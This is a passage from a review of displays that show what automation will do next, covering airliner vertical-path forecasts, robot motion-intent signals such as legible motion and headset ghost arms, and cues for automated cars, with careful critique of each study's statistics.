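In both cases the green line bent at the coming mode change well before the aircraft got there. Pilots without the line had to watch the speed approach its limit and judge when it would get there. Pilots with the line referred to the display when they told the controller they could not comply. Several also said how far away the overspeed was or how far past the waypoint they would reach the altitude. The crew in the CAMRN example had about a minute to decide about the air brakes.

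With only eight pilots, some differences will look large by chance. If the display had no effect, each comparison would have about one chance in twenty of reaching the 95 per cent level. If the seven comparisons were also independent, two or more would reach that level by chance only about 4 per cent of the time, so the two large gains are probably real. The 17-second gain is much less certain, because one comparison in five would reach the 80 per cent level by chance. Vakil charts each pilot's times as bars but prints only the average differences, so the spread among the pilots is hard to judge precisely.

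The experiment also did not count false alarms. Vakil told pilots in the briefing that they could press the button as often as they liked, and his results do not cover the runs in which nothing went wrong. A display that made pilots quicker to press the button, whether or not anything was wrong, would have scored well on his measure.

### Why the display helped in some cases and not others

Vakil concluded that the display helps when pilots would otherwise have to calculate something in their heads, but helps little when another instrument already shows the answer. Three of his four disappointing results fit this explanation well.

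In the first, the first officer switched modes just above the selected altitude, to give the passengers a smoother ride, and the aircraft descended straight through it. Pilots caught this on the altimeter, where their training had taught them to look. In the second, the first officer left out an intermediate altitude on the approach. Some pilots watched him dial the wrong number, and one remarked that a side view was the wrong place to catch such a mistake. (One pilot without the display never caught it and stayed too low for the whole segment.)

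The sudden climb copied an incident involving an Airbus A310 at Orly in September 1994. The first officer lowered the flaps a few seconds too early, while the aircraft was still too fast for them. A protective mode then pitched the nose up and added power to reach the altitude he had already selected in case they had to abandon the landing. Pilots in the study saw this at once on their main instrument and called off the landing. No forecast could have warned them much earlier, because the aircraft was not going to climb until the flaps moved. Afterwards they looked at the side view to find out why it had climbed, and they understood the cause better with the display.

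The tailwind result is harder to explain. The wind carried the aircraft off its planned descent path, and the speed rose as the automation tried to return to it. At 10 knots above the target speed, the automation switched from following the path to controlling speed. The speed instrument did not mark that threshold, so pilots without the display had to work out when the mode would change. The green line was supposed to replace that calculation, yet only one pilot appeared to use the forecast, and none mentioned the wind. Vakil had not expected this and suggested that the pilots lacked experience with the flight management system's vertical modes.

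When the ground transmitter for the landing beam failed, the autopilot held its current rate of descent, which would have brought the aircraft down short of the runway. The ordinary instruments did show this failure, since the pointer for the beam vanished and the mode label changed, so the 17-second gain is awkward to explain. If the gain is real, it probably came from pilots seeing the green line end before the runway, which they would otherwise have had to infer from the other instruments.

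Even without the display, pilots had much the same clues in all three cases, including an arc on the map that showed where the aircraft would reach its selected altitude. But in the two clear successes, the controller had just asked for something demanding, so the pilots had a reason to check whether the aircraft could do it. Without such a request in the tailwind descent, the pilots may not have thought to look. Both this explanation and Vakil's came after the results, and he ran no new experiment to distinguish them. The difference matters in practice because, if pilots need a reason to look, the display may help them less with events they don't expect.

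After each run, Vakil also asked the pilots what had happened, why, and what would have followed, and graded their answers on a three-step scale. Across all scenarios combined, they understood the events better with the display, a difference significant at the 90 per cent level. All eight rated the display at least somewhat valuable, though volunteers for such a study may well like new cockpit technology. Six wanted terrain added. The pilots cared little for the labels showing which control was holding the speed.

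### Seeing that nothing is wrong

A forecast can also stop pilots from fixing a problem that does not exist. The CAMRN descent, in which the aircraft seems far too high but will reach the waypoint correctly, comes from a NASA experiment by Etherington and colleagues. Ten airline crews flew from Washington to New York in a full-motion simulator with screens like those of a Boeing 787. The crews were very experienced, and the captains averaged 25,400 flight hours.

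Without the green line, every pilot extended the air brakes after the controller slowed the aircraft, and kept them out until it was back on the planned path. With the line, pilots could see that they would meet the required altitude and speed at CAMRN without braking. The difference was 500 pounds of fuel in an 8,000-foot descent.

That figure compares a descent with braking and a descent without it. It does not show how much fuel the display would save on average, because Etherington and colleagues do not say how many crews left the brakes alone. They do say that many pilots quickly forgot about the display when they got busy and went back to using the brakes. The training may also have made the result look better. Before the test, the crews watched a video of this same arrival with the same speed instruction and saw it again in a practice flight, so a pilot who left the brakes alone may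 have been remembering the training.

Most of the other results are ratings. Pilots filled in the System Usability Scale, rating how far they agreed with ten statements about qualities such as ease of use and needless complexity. The display scored 81.5 and 85 out of 100 in the two crew roles, flying and monitoring, and scores above 80.3 count as excellent. Pilots rated its acceptability just over 6 out of 7 on average, and it did not increase their workload. One pilot wrote, "I know instantly if I'll make a crossing restriction".

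These scores show that pilots liked the display and found it easy to use, but not whether it would expose a serious mistake. The crews faced equipment failures, but the researchers designed those to test other new displays. They tested the green line only with ordinary speed and altitude instructions from air traffic control. Nobody set a vertical speed in place of an angle, for example, to see whether the crew would spot the line running into the ground.

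An earlier NASA study came closer to this. *Analysis of Pilot Feedback Regarding the Use of State Awareness Technologies*, by Evans, Young and colleagues, covers 11 crews who flew more than 220 short flights between November 2015 and January 2016. The researchers compared four new displays, including the green line, with a standard cockpit. Some flights included problems, such as an autothrottle that disconnected or a tailwind much stronger than the computer expected. The tailwind caused unexpected mode changes, much as in Vakil's scenario. The paper deals only with questionnaires, so it doesn't show whether crews caught these changes sooner with the line. Of the 87 questionnaires about the green line, 37 came from flights in which nothing went wrong.

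In 18 cases, the same crew flew the same scenario with and without the line. Pilots in both roles reported slightly less workload and better situation awareness with the line. For the awareness score, pilots rate how well they understood the situation, how much attention it demanded, and how much attention they had to give. The score is understanding minus the difference between demand and supply, so a pilot who has confidently misunderstood the situation will score well.

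Pilots who were monitoring found the automation and its information less complex with the green line, while those who were flying found them more complex. All the pilots in Vakil's experiment were monitoring, so the time savings he found may not apply to pilots who are flying. Several comments also show that the line takes some learning. Pilots asked for a clearer distinction between the green line and the white one that shows the current direction of flight, and some thought the display might suit less experienced pilots better, since they have seen fewer mode changes.

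Because busy pilots can forget to check the display, Evans and colleagues also tested adding warnings. The system put a blue-green circle on the line where the aircraft would have too much or too little energy, for instance where it would be too high and too fast to land. It also put a message on the warning screen. The warnings got a C for usability, compared with an A-minus for the line alone. Pilots complained of incorrect indications, small symbols and confusing wording, and the pilot flying reported a higher workload than with the standard cockpit. The warnings were at an early stage of development, so these results are weak evidence against the idea.

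### Better labels instead of a drawn path

A clearer description of the current mode might let pilots predict the automation's next move without a picture of it. Feary and colleagues tested this on the MD-11, a three-engined airliner whose vertical guidance software used 289 rules to choose its modes and targets. The standard mode display described how the autopilot was controlling the aircraft. For example, PITCH and IDLE meant that it was holding speed with the elevators while the engines idled.

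The MD-11 used this pair of labels for several purposes. If air traffic control kept the aircraft high for too long, the computer would descend at close to maximum speed to get back to the planned path. If the planned path was too steep, the computer would hold a lower speed until the path flattened out and met the aircraft. Both cases appeared as PITCH and IDLE, and only the target speed differed. The new display called the first LATE DESCENT and the second DESCENT OVERSPEED, so the pilot could tell what the automation's goal was.

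Twenty-seven MD-11 pilots took part in three groups. The first used the standard labels. The second used the same labels but had a lesson of up to two hours on vertical guidance the night before. The third had the same lesson and used the new labels. All the pilots flew from Portland to Seattle in a simulator, which the experimenters stopped eight times to ask what the automation was doing and what it would do next. Pilots answered one of these questions by setting a device like a slide rule to show what they expected the mode display to read after the next event.

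Pilots with the new labels got 91 per cent of these predictions right. Those with only the lesson got 86 per cent, and those with neither got 79 per cent. The difference between the last two groups was not statistically significant. The group with the new labels had the least experience of the aircraft, an average of 604 hours compared with 1,672 in the group with neither, which makes its lead more impressive.

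But part of that lead may come from an easier test. Feary and colleagues point out that pilots with the new display had to predict one plain label, while the others had to predict two technical ones. All the pilots also answered the same written quiz about the next situation, and their overall scores were much closer, at 83 per cent with the new labels, 77 with the lesson alone and 79 with neither. Even the quiz used the new display's names for what the aircraft was doing. The largest gap was on a question about the altitude target, which 96 per cent of the group with the new labels answered correctly, against 64 per cent of the group with neither.

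The new labels described only what the automation was doing at that moment, so they were an improved status display. If clearer labels alone improve prediction, pilots may get some of the benefit of an intention display without a simulation. No trial has compared clear labels with a drawn path. One drawback of labels is that pilots must read them, and in this study the experimenters stopped the flight to question the pilots. Rosenkrans (2008), in *Autoflight Audit*, quotes Boeing researchers who found that 30 to 40 per cent of mode changes go unnoticed in normal use, although a green box appears around each new label.

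### Side views for pilots who are steering

In several other trials, pilots used side views while flying the aircraft themselves. These trials test the older kind of predictor display more than a display of what the automation will do next, but they give some idea of how pilots use side views.

Oman, Kendra and colleagues, in *Vertical Navigation Displays*, had 16 pilots fly simulated approaches with four display formats. One was a moving map with an altitude arc. Another added a side view with a predicted path, which appeared when the pilot pressed a button. A third gave equivalent information in numbers, and the fourth had numbers but no vertical guidance. Vertical guidance cut the pilots' height errors by as much as half without adding to their workload. One of the formats with guidance was numerical, so the improvement can't be attributed to the picture alone.

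A group at Delft University of Technology has built a series of side views that show what the aircraft could do, rather than what it will do. The display outlines all the combinations of speed and climb rate the aircraft can sustain. In *Design and Evaluation of Vertical Situation Display Reflecting Aircraft Configuration Changes*, Van Geel, Borst and colleagues (2025) added dashed outlines that show how this range would shift if the pilot lowered the flaps or the landing gear. This resembles Warner's exploratory prediction, except that the pilot doesn't have to try the input first.

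Sixteen pilots flew approaches and abandoned landings with the new display and with a plainer one. In some runs the flaps or the gear failed to respond properly. Pilots discovered these failures sooner with the new display, but the difference was not statistically significant, so we can't tell from this trial whether the preview helps. With the new display, pilots also kept a larger margin above the minimum speed and spent less time below it on final approach, but they strayed further from their target speed. They preferred the new display and felt better able to predict dangerous situations with it.

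Earlier versions had similarly mixed results. According to van Geel and colleagues, 12 professional pilots who used one to avoid terrain and other aircraft flew no better than with a simpler side view. The pilots felt more confident and reported less workload but reacted more slowly, which van Geel and colleagues attributed to having more information to take in. A later version, tested on eight licensed pilots and eight novices, made people fly more consistently but had no significant effect on safety.

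These slower reactions contrast with the large time savings in Vakil's experiment. One likely reason is that the Delft displays gave pilots a range of possibilities to choose from, while Vakil's green line showed a single path. In his two successful scenarios, pilots only had to see that the path missed the target.

### What airlines actually got

Engineers had proposed a side view long before these trials. *An Integrated Display for Vertical Situation Awareness in Commercial Transport Airplanes* argued in 1986 that a picture would let pilots compare their vertical situation with what lay ahead. In *Staying Ahead of the Automation*, Prevot and Palmer (2000) developed a version for crews who rely heavily on automation in the busy airspace around airports, and evaluated it in a NASA simulator. Boeing began offering a side view on the 737 in 2003, both for new aircraft and for those already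 in service. Airlines can now also have one on the Boeing 777 and 787 and the Airbus A350.

These displays show the planned path and a straight line in the aircraft's present direction of flight. On the 737 and 787 they also show the terrain. That would have been enough at Strasbourg, because the steady descent made a straight line a good forecast. It would also help with some everyday mistakes. Rosenkrans describes a Boeing 757 crew in 2007 who chose a descent mode that did not apply the approach's altitude limits, and were at about 9,400 feet just before a waypoint where the minimum was 10,000. A side view would have shown the line passing below that limit.

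According to Etherington and colleagues, the displays in service leave out the predicted path and coming mode changes, even when the automation is already set to change mode. Vakil's two clear gains came from showing this information. In his steep descent, a straight line extending the current path would have stayed steep and would not have shown that a protective mode was about to make the descent shallower. Airlines therefore got a display that helps with a steady descent into a hillside, but helps much less with the mode changes that surprise crews in ordinary service.

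A mode change can also make an aircraft turn too far. In another of Rosenkrans's cases from 2007, a Boeing 737 was turning to a heading of 325 degrees when it hit the wake of another aircraft. This switched the autopilot out of the mode that would have stopped the turn. Neither pilot noticed until air traffic control corrected them, when they were about 70 degrees off course. A forecast on the map would have shown the turn continuing past the assigned heading. The crews in NASA's experiment wanted to keep the green line on the horizontal map too, though without its text labels.

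Regulators meanwhile focused on making the current mode more visible. In 2006 the United States revised its design standard for autopilots for the first time since 1964. According to Rosenkrans, the accompanying guidance recommends boxing or flashing the label of a newly engaged mode for about ten seconds to draw attention to it. The Strasbourg A320 already had a ten-second box, and Boeing's researchers had found that pilots often missed boxes of this kind.

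Boeing's researchers went further and designed a new autopilot interface from scratch. It had seven modes instead of the 25 or so on a typical airliner, with labels such as CLIMB and LEFT TURN that describe the aircraft's behaviour. When a pilot dialled in a new target, a preview line would show its effect. Randall Mumaw, one of the researchers, later gave an economic explanation for why cockpits changed so little. It fits this case well, because an airline would have had to retrain its pilots for an aircraft that no longer worked like the rest of its fleet. The side view was much easier to adopt because it added a picture without changing the autopilot's modes.

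Mumaw's proposal, the extra "interpreter" screen, is meant to avoid these drawbacks, but it had reached only an initial evaluation when he published it in 2021. *Evaluation of onboard system state and path awareness technologies during transport operations* (Etherington, Kramer and colleagues, 2020) describes a related NASA test that he also worked on. The test used guided discussion and pilots' comments to compare a concept called the Automation Function Configuration Display with a cockpit modelled on the 787. Such discussion can reveal confusing symbols, but it can't measure how soon a pilot would notice a wrong mode.

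The economic explanation is less convincing for NASA's green line, which would be added to a side-view display already available for many aircraft. Pilots would need little retraining, although a manufacturer would probably have to show regulators that the forecast followed the autopilot's rules correctly. The researchers behind the line think that fuel savings could pay for it, even on older aircraft. They suggest checking this by running several days of real arrivals through a computer model, with and without air brakes, and without pilots. That would measure how much fuel the braking wastes, but not how many crews would stop braking if they had the line. Some crews in the simulator went back to braking as soon as they got busy.

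## How can a robot show where it is about to move?

A robot can show its next move through a headset, a projection on the floor, lights, a screen, a vibrating bracelet, speech, or the shape of its motion. Unlike a pilot, who sits facing the display, a person working beside a robot often has no screen to look at, is busy with another job, and may be standing where the arm is about to go.

A robot's computer usually plans the whole motion before the robot moves. For an arm with seven joints, each pose is a set of seven angles. A planning program produces a list of poses that takes the arm from start to goal without it hitting anything, but a person beside the arm sees only its current pose.

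It is difficult to guess where a robot is heading from the start of its movement because many planning programs look for any safe path, not the one a person would take. Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015), in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, describe a common type that tries random poses and links the ones it can reach safely until it has a path to the goal. The program then shortens the path, but the robot's hand may still seem to be heading for one cup until just before it picks up another. People predict each other's next moves from glances and gestures, but Walker, Hedayati and colleagues (2018), in *Communicating Robot Motion Intent with Augmented Reality*, point out that this may not work for a drone, which lacks human or animal features.

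A robot arm probably follows its plan more closely than an airliner does, so a display can often draw the plan without simulating anything. The exception is a robot that reacts to people, because it may stop following its plan as soon as somebody steps in front of it.

### What each method can convey

*How to Communicate Robot Motion Intent* (Pascher, Schneegass and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 77 papers and found 172 separate signals in them. Just over half announced a motion. The others reported the robot's state (39), prompted the person to do something, such as open a door (27), or called for attention (13). The robot gave 114 of the signals, 50 came from something the person wore or held, and 8 came from the surroundings.

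| Method | What it can convey | What the viewer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Headset | Goal, path in three dimensions, space the robot will fill, timing if labelled | Wear it and face the robot, because the picture covers only part of the view |
| Projection on a floor or table | Direction, path or area on that surface | Keep the surface in view |
| Lights | That a move is starting, or its direction | Know the code |
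| Screen | Goal, path, space and timing | Look away from the robot and match the picture to the room |
| Vibrating bracelet | That the robot is about to act | Wear it and know what the vibration means |
| Speech | Goal, rough path, what the person should do | Hear it and understand it in time |
| The motion itself | Goal | Watch from a good angle and know the possible goals |

Projecting the planned path onto the floor suits a robot that drives along it. In a study by Chadalavada and others, summarised by Pascher and colleagues, a robotic forklift projected its future path in front of it. This let people choose safer walking paths and come closer without setting off the robot's safety shutdown. However, objects can block the light, bright rooms wash it out, and an arm that moves through the air has no surface along its path to project onto.

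Lights are cheap and easy to notice but carry little information. In a study by Hetherington and others, participants found projected arrows easier to understand and more socially acceptable than flashing lights. A signal's position also matters. When LeMasurier and others compared ways for a humanoid robot to signal that it was about to move, people found a lit bracelet near the work area the most noticeable and least confusing.

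A vibrating bracelet works even when the person is looking elsewhere. Mullen and others found that vibration helped people notice sooner that they were in the robot's way, and that combining it with a picture in a headset worked better than either alone. This makes sense because the vibration gets the person's attention and the picture shows where the robot is going.

A headset can also mark the space a robot will need. One design in the review, by Tsamis and others, put a see-through red sphere around the arm and a trail of small spheres along its path. It reduced the robot's idle time, and people reported feeling safer.

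### Predictable and legible motion

A robot can also reveal its goal by changing how it moves, without extra equipment. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) distinguishes two properties of motion that earlier researchers had often treated as one. Predictable motion is what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. Legible motion lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it quickly and confidently.

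Moving predictably conflicts with showing the goal early when possible goals are close together. If two cups stand side by side, a straight reach for the right-hand one is predictable, but at first it points almost equally at both. A reach that curves out to the right is less predictable, but it rules out the left-hand cup much sooner.

Dragan and Srinivasa model the observer as someone who expects the robot to be efficient. Efficiency is measured by a cost, such as the length of the path. If the hand started at S and has reached Q, the probability that it is heading for goal G is

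P(G | S→Q) = (1/Z) × P(G) × exp(−C(S→Q) − V(Q→G)) / exp(−V(S→G))

Here C(S→Q) is the cost of the motion so far, V(Q→G) is the lowest possible cost of finishing from Q, and V(S→G) is the lowest possible cost of the whole trip. P(G) is how likely the goal seemed before the hand moved, and Z makes the goals' probabilities add up to one. The exponentials combine to exp(−detour), where the detour is the extra cost of going to G by way of Q. A goal therefore becomes less likely the further the hand has gone out of its way to reach it.

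In an example with invented numbers, the two cups are 40 centimetres in front of the hand, one 5 centimetres to the left of centre and the other 5 centimetres to the right. Both are equally likely targets before the hand moves, and the cost function is path length in centimetres. The hand moves straight towards the right-hand cup. After it has travelled 10 centimetres forward, it has made no detour if the target is the right-hand cup, and a detour of 0.41 centimetres if the target is the left-hand one. Since exp(−0.41) is 0.66, the probability that the target is the right-hand cup is 1/(1 + 0.66), or 60 per cent.

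On the curved path, the hand is 7 centimetres right of centre at that point. The detours are now 1.96 centimetres for the right-hand cup and 4.21 for the left-hand one, so the probability of the right-hand cup is 90 per cent. The table continues the calculation at the halfway point, where the curved path is 8 centimetres right of centre, and at three quarters, where it is 7.

| Forward travel | Straight path | Curved path |
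|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 60% | 90% |
| 20 cm | 77% | 97% |
| 30 cm | 96% | More than 99% |

The curve makes the reach only about 2 centimetres longer. The planning program finds such a path by maximising the average probability of the true goal over the motion, giving the most weight to the early part.

In a two-goal case like this one, moving further from the wrong goal always raises the score, so the program exaggerates the path without limit. A real observer would stop comparing cups and wonder whether the robot was broken. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore capped the cost of the path. They tested seven levels of exaggeration online, showing 297 people a dot moving towards one of two goals. More exaggeration helped people name the goal sooner up to a point, after which it brought no further gain. Another 90 people saw only the first half of the motion. They were best at judging the goal at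 the intermediate level, and with the widest curve they more often suspected that the dot was going to neither goal.

An earlier experiment, with 432 people recruited online, compared a predictable and a legible path in videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB and a human. Some participants stopped the video as soon as they knew the goal. Legible paths averaged 6.75 on a score that combined speed and correctness, compared with 5.73 for predictable paths and 2.5 expected from random guessing. The difference was statistically significant but small, and the type of path explained about 2 per cent of the variation.

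Another set of participants imagined the motion first and then rated how well the video matched it. They found the straight path more expected for the dot and the human, but not for HERB. When Dragan and Srinivasa asked five more people how HERB would reach for the object, they got five different answers. One thought the robot's hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, and another expected it to move one joint at a time. The formula needs a single cost function that captures what the observer expects, but there may not be one that suits everyone when the robot is unfamiliar.

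### Making tea with a robot

Dragan and colleagues then tested the idea on a real robot. Eighteen people worked with it to fill tea orders. The robot reached for one of four coloured cups, and the person had to work out which one and fetch the matching ingredients. Each person worked with legible, predictable and "functional" motion, the last produced by an ordinary random-pose planner. The main measurement came from the third order, when the robot was choosing between two cups close together.

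People identified the cup in 33 per cent less time with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 people were faster with it. They took by far the longest with functional motion, but that comparison was harsh because the researchers had generated several functional paths and picked the least legible. When the cups were far apart, legible and predictable motion worked equally well.

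Most of the time saved was lost before the order was finished. Total task time was slightly shorter with legible motion, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.27). The videos showed that some people identified the cup early and started on the ingredients, but then lost time looking back at the robot to check that they had been right. They might stop checking after a week of working with the same robot, but each person in the study did only a few orders.

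People also tended to misjudge the legible motion as the more predictable one, and some described the straight reach as inefficient. In a follow-up, 16 people watched videos without having to work out the goal, and they chose the straight reach as the one they had expected about 70 per cent of the time. It seems that people call a motion natural when it makes their job easier, so asking them how predictable a robot is may not measure predictability. Some also read purposes into the functional motion, and one said that the robot had "tricked" them, although a random search had produced its path.

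Legible motion shows the robot's goal but little about which space the arm will pass through. How well it works also depends on where the observer is. Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa point out in *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization* that earlier methods assumed an observer who could see everything, whereas a real person has one point of view. In the cup example, someone sitting level with the table and off to one side might hardly see the curve. A separate signal can avoid this problem. In a study by Che and others, summarised by Pascher and colleagues, a vibrating bracelet warned people that a mobile robot was about to steer around them. The bracelet conveyed the robot's intention better than legible motion alone, and people trusted the robot more.

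### A ghost arm in a headset

A headset seems the obvious way to show the full path of a robot's arm. Rosen, Whitney and colleagues (2017), in *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays*, tested one on 32 people. Each person judged 14 planned motions of a Baxter robot, deciding whether each would hit blocks on a table. The blocks partly hid one another, so nobody could see all of them from one place.

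Each participant did the task in three ways. With the headset, they saw the planned motion as a row of blue ghost arms over the real robot and blocks, and could walk around them. On a flat screen, they saw the same ghost arms with a three-dimensional scan of the table, and changed the view with a mouse and keyboard. With no display, they watched the arm move and pressed a button to stop it if they thought it was about to hit something.

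| | Headset | Flat screen | No display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 76% | 66% | 60% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.79 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Seconds per motion | 11.95 | 19.39 | Not comparable |
| Workload, out of 100 | 35.4 | 42.3 | 37.1 |

Sensitivity corrects for a tendency to favour one answer, such as calling every motion a collision. Someone without that tendency who had a sensitivity of 1.79 would catch about 81 per cent of the collisions and wrongly flag 19 per cent of the safe motions. With a sensitivity of 0.94, they would catch 68 per cent of the collisions and wrongly flag 32 per cent of the safe motions.

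The headset was significantly more accurate than both alternatives. According to the paper's summary, it cut the time by 62 per cent compared with the screen, but the two averages give a cut of 38 per cent. The flat screen was not significantly better than no display, even though it showed the same plan as the headset. People complained that moving the view around with a mouse was cumbersome and confusing. An accurate drawing of the plan is evidently not enough if the viewer has to work out how it fits the room.

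People always did the no-display condition first, so they had some practice before they used the headset or the screen. This makes the screen's poor result more striking, and it may make the headset look slightly better than it should compared with no display. The order of headset and screen alternated, so the comparison between them is fairer.

Even with the headset, people misjudged about one motion in four. The picture was sometimes misaligned with the robot, and the headset couldn't hide the parts of a ghost arm that should have been behind a block. Twelve seconds is also a long time to spend checking each movement. The arm stayed still while people studied the plan, so the experiment shows how well they could inspect a motion in advance, but not whether they would have stopped a moving arm sooner. Rosen and colleagues had people stop a moving arm only in the condition without a display.

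### Drones and robots behind walls

Walker and colleagues compared several headset displays for a drone that flew near people while they worked. The first, NavPoints, drew lines to the drone's next destinations and labelled them with arrival times, waiting times and speeds. The second showed an arrow along the planned path. The third made the drone look like a large floating eye that looked toward where the drone was about to go. According to IEEE Spectrum's *AR Makes Robots Better Co-Workers*, people did their tasks best with NavPoints and liked it most, while the arrow worked reasonably well but gave less detail. One participant understood the eye but said it made them "very nervous".

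NavPoints was also the only one of the three to include times. Someone sharing a workspace with a drone needs to know when it will arrive and how long it will stay, as well as where it is going. But NavPoints differed from the arrow in other ways too, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the times contributed.

A headset can also show someone a robot that is out of sight. Gu, Cosgun and colleagues (2021), in *Seeing Thru Walls*, had 18 people fetch objects from around the corners of a T-shaped corridor where a mobile robot was driving. Each person fetched five objects with no display, five with a model of the robot visible through the wall, and five with the model plus an arrow to the robot's goal. They wore headphones playing industrial noise so that they couldn't hear the robot coming.

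Participants rated the risk of collision at 4.1 out of 7 with no display, 2.8 with the model, and 2.3 with the model and arrow, and the arrow's additional effect was significant. They also felt less obstructed with the model and arrow than with no display (5.6 against 4.4 for perceived efficiency), but adding the arrow did not significantly improve this score. Most of the improvement came from the model, which is a status display because it shows only the robot's present position. Twelve of the 18 participants named the model as the most helpful part.

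The actual times did not improve. People took 24.6 seconds per object with no display, 25.6 with the model and 25.1 with both, and these differences were not significant. Pascher and colleagues' review says that this display improved "task efficiency", but only the ratings support that claim.

People with the full display also spent more time within a metre of the robot, 6.0 seconds compared with 4.4 seconds without a display. Gu and colleagues suggest that knowing the robot's movements made people comfortable near it. They also conclude that the display increased physical safety, which is harder to accept because they did not count collisions and people got closer to the robot. Everyone went through the conditions in the same order, so some of the comfort may have come from getting used to the robot.

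The arrow showed the plan, which was not always what the robot would do. If somebody came too close in front of the robot, it slowed down and then backed away. The arrow pointed to the goal throughout, so it gave no warning of the reversal. To forecast the robot's movements, the display would also have had to predict the person's.

### Handing over an object

In a handover, the person can use the display to correct the robot's mistake. In *Visualizing Robot Intent for Object Handovers with Augmented Reality*, Newbury, Cosgun and colleagues (2021) asked 16 people to hand an 8-centimetre cube to a robot arm. A headset drew an outline of the cube where the robot's camera system had located it, and a ghost gripper where the real one would close. It did not draw the path, but the gripper moved in a straight line.

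In half the trials, the researchers added an error averaging 10 centimetres to the cube's estimated position. This was larger than the cube's width, so the gripper would have missed unless the person moved the cube. People who could see the ghost gripper quickly moved their hand to its position and kept still. Without it, they kept adjusting as the arm approached.

Each condition continued until everyone had completed three handovers, 48 in all. The table gives the failed attempts along the way.

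| | No display | Display |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate position | 4 | 4 |
| Added error | 10 | 4 |

This is one of the few robot experiments to count failures, and its results make sense because the display helped only when there was a mistake to correct. But the numbers are so small that, even if every attempt were independent, a difference as large as 10 against 4 would arise by chance about one time in six.

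The ratings improved more clearly with the display. On a five-point scale, trust rose from 3.06 to 3.94, understanding of the robot's goals from 3.59 to 4.50, and perceived safety from 3.78 to 4.31. The paper's conclusion also lists fluency as a significant improvement, but its analysis gives p = 0.105 for that measure.

### Announcing the plan aloud

Headsets are a poor fit for someone being washed or fed by a robot. Wang, Küçüktabak and colleagues built a system that turns a robot's plan into spoken sentences (*CoRI*, 2025). It starts with a camera image and a list of planned points, each with a time, position, speed, gripper state and intended force.

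The program splits the robot's plan wherever the gripper opens or closes, contact begins or ends, or the hand pauses for more than two seconds. It draws each piece on the camera image, using colour to show speed and force. A vision model describes what the piece appears to do, and a language model turns the description into one sentence for the user. The system's only information about the task is this image, so it has to infer that a cloth moving along a forearm means washing.

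The robot speaks the first sentence before it moves. Each later movement starts halfway through the sentence that announces it, so a six-second sentence gives three seconds' notice. That may be enough time for a person to open their mouth for a spoon, if the important words come first.

Sixteen people tried the system with simulated bathing, simulated shaving and feeding. They rated it above silence and above a scripted robot that said only which part of the body it was moving towards. All the differences were significant, but the script was a weak comparison because it left out force, speed and what the user should do. Wang and colleagues also used a language model to check whether the sentences agreed with a full written description of each movement. The average score was 0.95 out of 1. This check catches false statements, but a sentence could leave out something important and still score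 well.

The experiment did not measure whether people moved correctly or stopped the robot when they should have. The system also needs a complete plan in advance, which rules out many robots with learned behaviour.

### What researchers count

Most of the findings that Pascher and colleagues summarise concern how well people understood the robot, how safe they felt, how much they trusted it and how quickly they worked. Yet in 47 of the 77 papers the person is an observer, who mainly supervises the robot and steps in if necessary. The useful measures for observers would be how often they intervene correctly and how much lead time they have.

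Aubert and others had a robot and a person take objects from the same bins, and put small displays on the bins to show which bin the robot would use next. The displays did not significantly reduce the number of physical conflicts. However, Newbury and colleagues cite a study by Gruenefeld and others in which a headset display of a robot arm's coming motion made safety shutdowns less likely when people worked near the arm.

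Collisions are hard to study because researchers rightly prevent them. Gu and colleagues' robot backed away from people, and Newbury and colleagues slowed their robot arm for the last 7 centimetres. With these precautions, there may be no collisions with either a good display or a bad one, so researchers can compare only ratings and times.

*Evaluating the Impact of Adaptive Extended Reality on Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) counted collisions as ten people worked under five conditions, ranging from plain reality to full virtual reality. All five collisions happened with the basic augmented-reality display, and the averages imply that four of the ten people had at least one. None happened in plain reality or with a second augmented-reality version, AR+. The overall difference was significant (p = 0.003), but no single pair of conditions differed significantly after correction for multiple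 comparisons. With so few people, this is only a hint that graphics might distract people from the robot or hide it.

*Do Robots Need Body Language* (2026) compares ways for robots to signal their motion in spaces they share with people, and *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC* (2026) compares augmented reality with mobile interfaces. *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication* (2026) combines several kinds of signal and tests them both online and with real robots. Testing in both settings is useful because people working beside a robot usually can't give it their full attention, as they can when watching a video.

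## What should an automated car show about its next manoeuvre?

The driver of an automated car watches displays much as a pilot does. Pedestrians are more like people working beside a robot arm, and they have no display to look at unless the car has a signal on the outside. The car may also carry passengers, who have no controls. What each of them should see depends on what they can do about the next manoeuvre and how many seconds they have to act.

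### Who needs to know, and how soon

At Level 2 of driving automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road and step in without being asked. Feierle, Beller and Bengler (2019) argue in *Head-Up Displays in Urban Partially Automated Driving* that this driver needs to know the car's planned actions as well as its present ones, because the automation may reach its limits at any moment. At Level 3, drivers may read or watch a film until the car issues a takeover request. At Level 4, the car handles the whole trip, so everyone inside is effectively a passenger.

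*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review, defines takeover time as the interval between the takeover request and the start of manual driving. The car has to give more warning than that. Drivers had 5 seconds of warning in *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time*, 8 in *Highly automated driving*, and 30 in *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, a simulator study in which they lay back and could sometimes sleep. At 100 kilometres per hour, a car covers 139 metres in 5 seconds and 833 metres in 30.

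Pedestrians often have less time than any of these drivers. In the virtual-reality experiment in *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition* (2025), one version of the car lit a "WALK" sign when it was 25 metres from the pedestrian and travelling at 7 metres per second. If the car failed to slow down, it would reach the pedestrian in 3.6 seconds. Crossing a 3.5-metre lane at an ordinary walking pace takes about 2.7 seconds, so anyone who believed a mistaken sign would have to step out within 0.9 seconds to get across in time.

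| Person | What they need to know in advance | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Driver supervising the car | What it will do, and whether it has detected the hazard | Depends on when the driver notices |
| Driver called back to the wheel | Why, what to do, and when the automation will stop driving | 5 to 8 seconds in these experiments, or 30 after lying back |
| Passenger | Whether to expect a stop, a swerve or a change of route | No deadline, but enough notice to avoid a fright |
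| Pedestrian | Whether this car will stop for them | Often 3 or 4 seconds |

### Paths, reasons, predictions and signs

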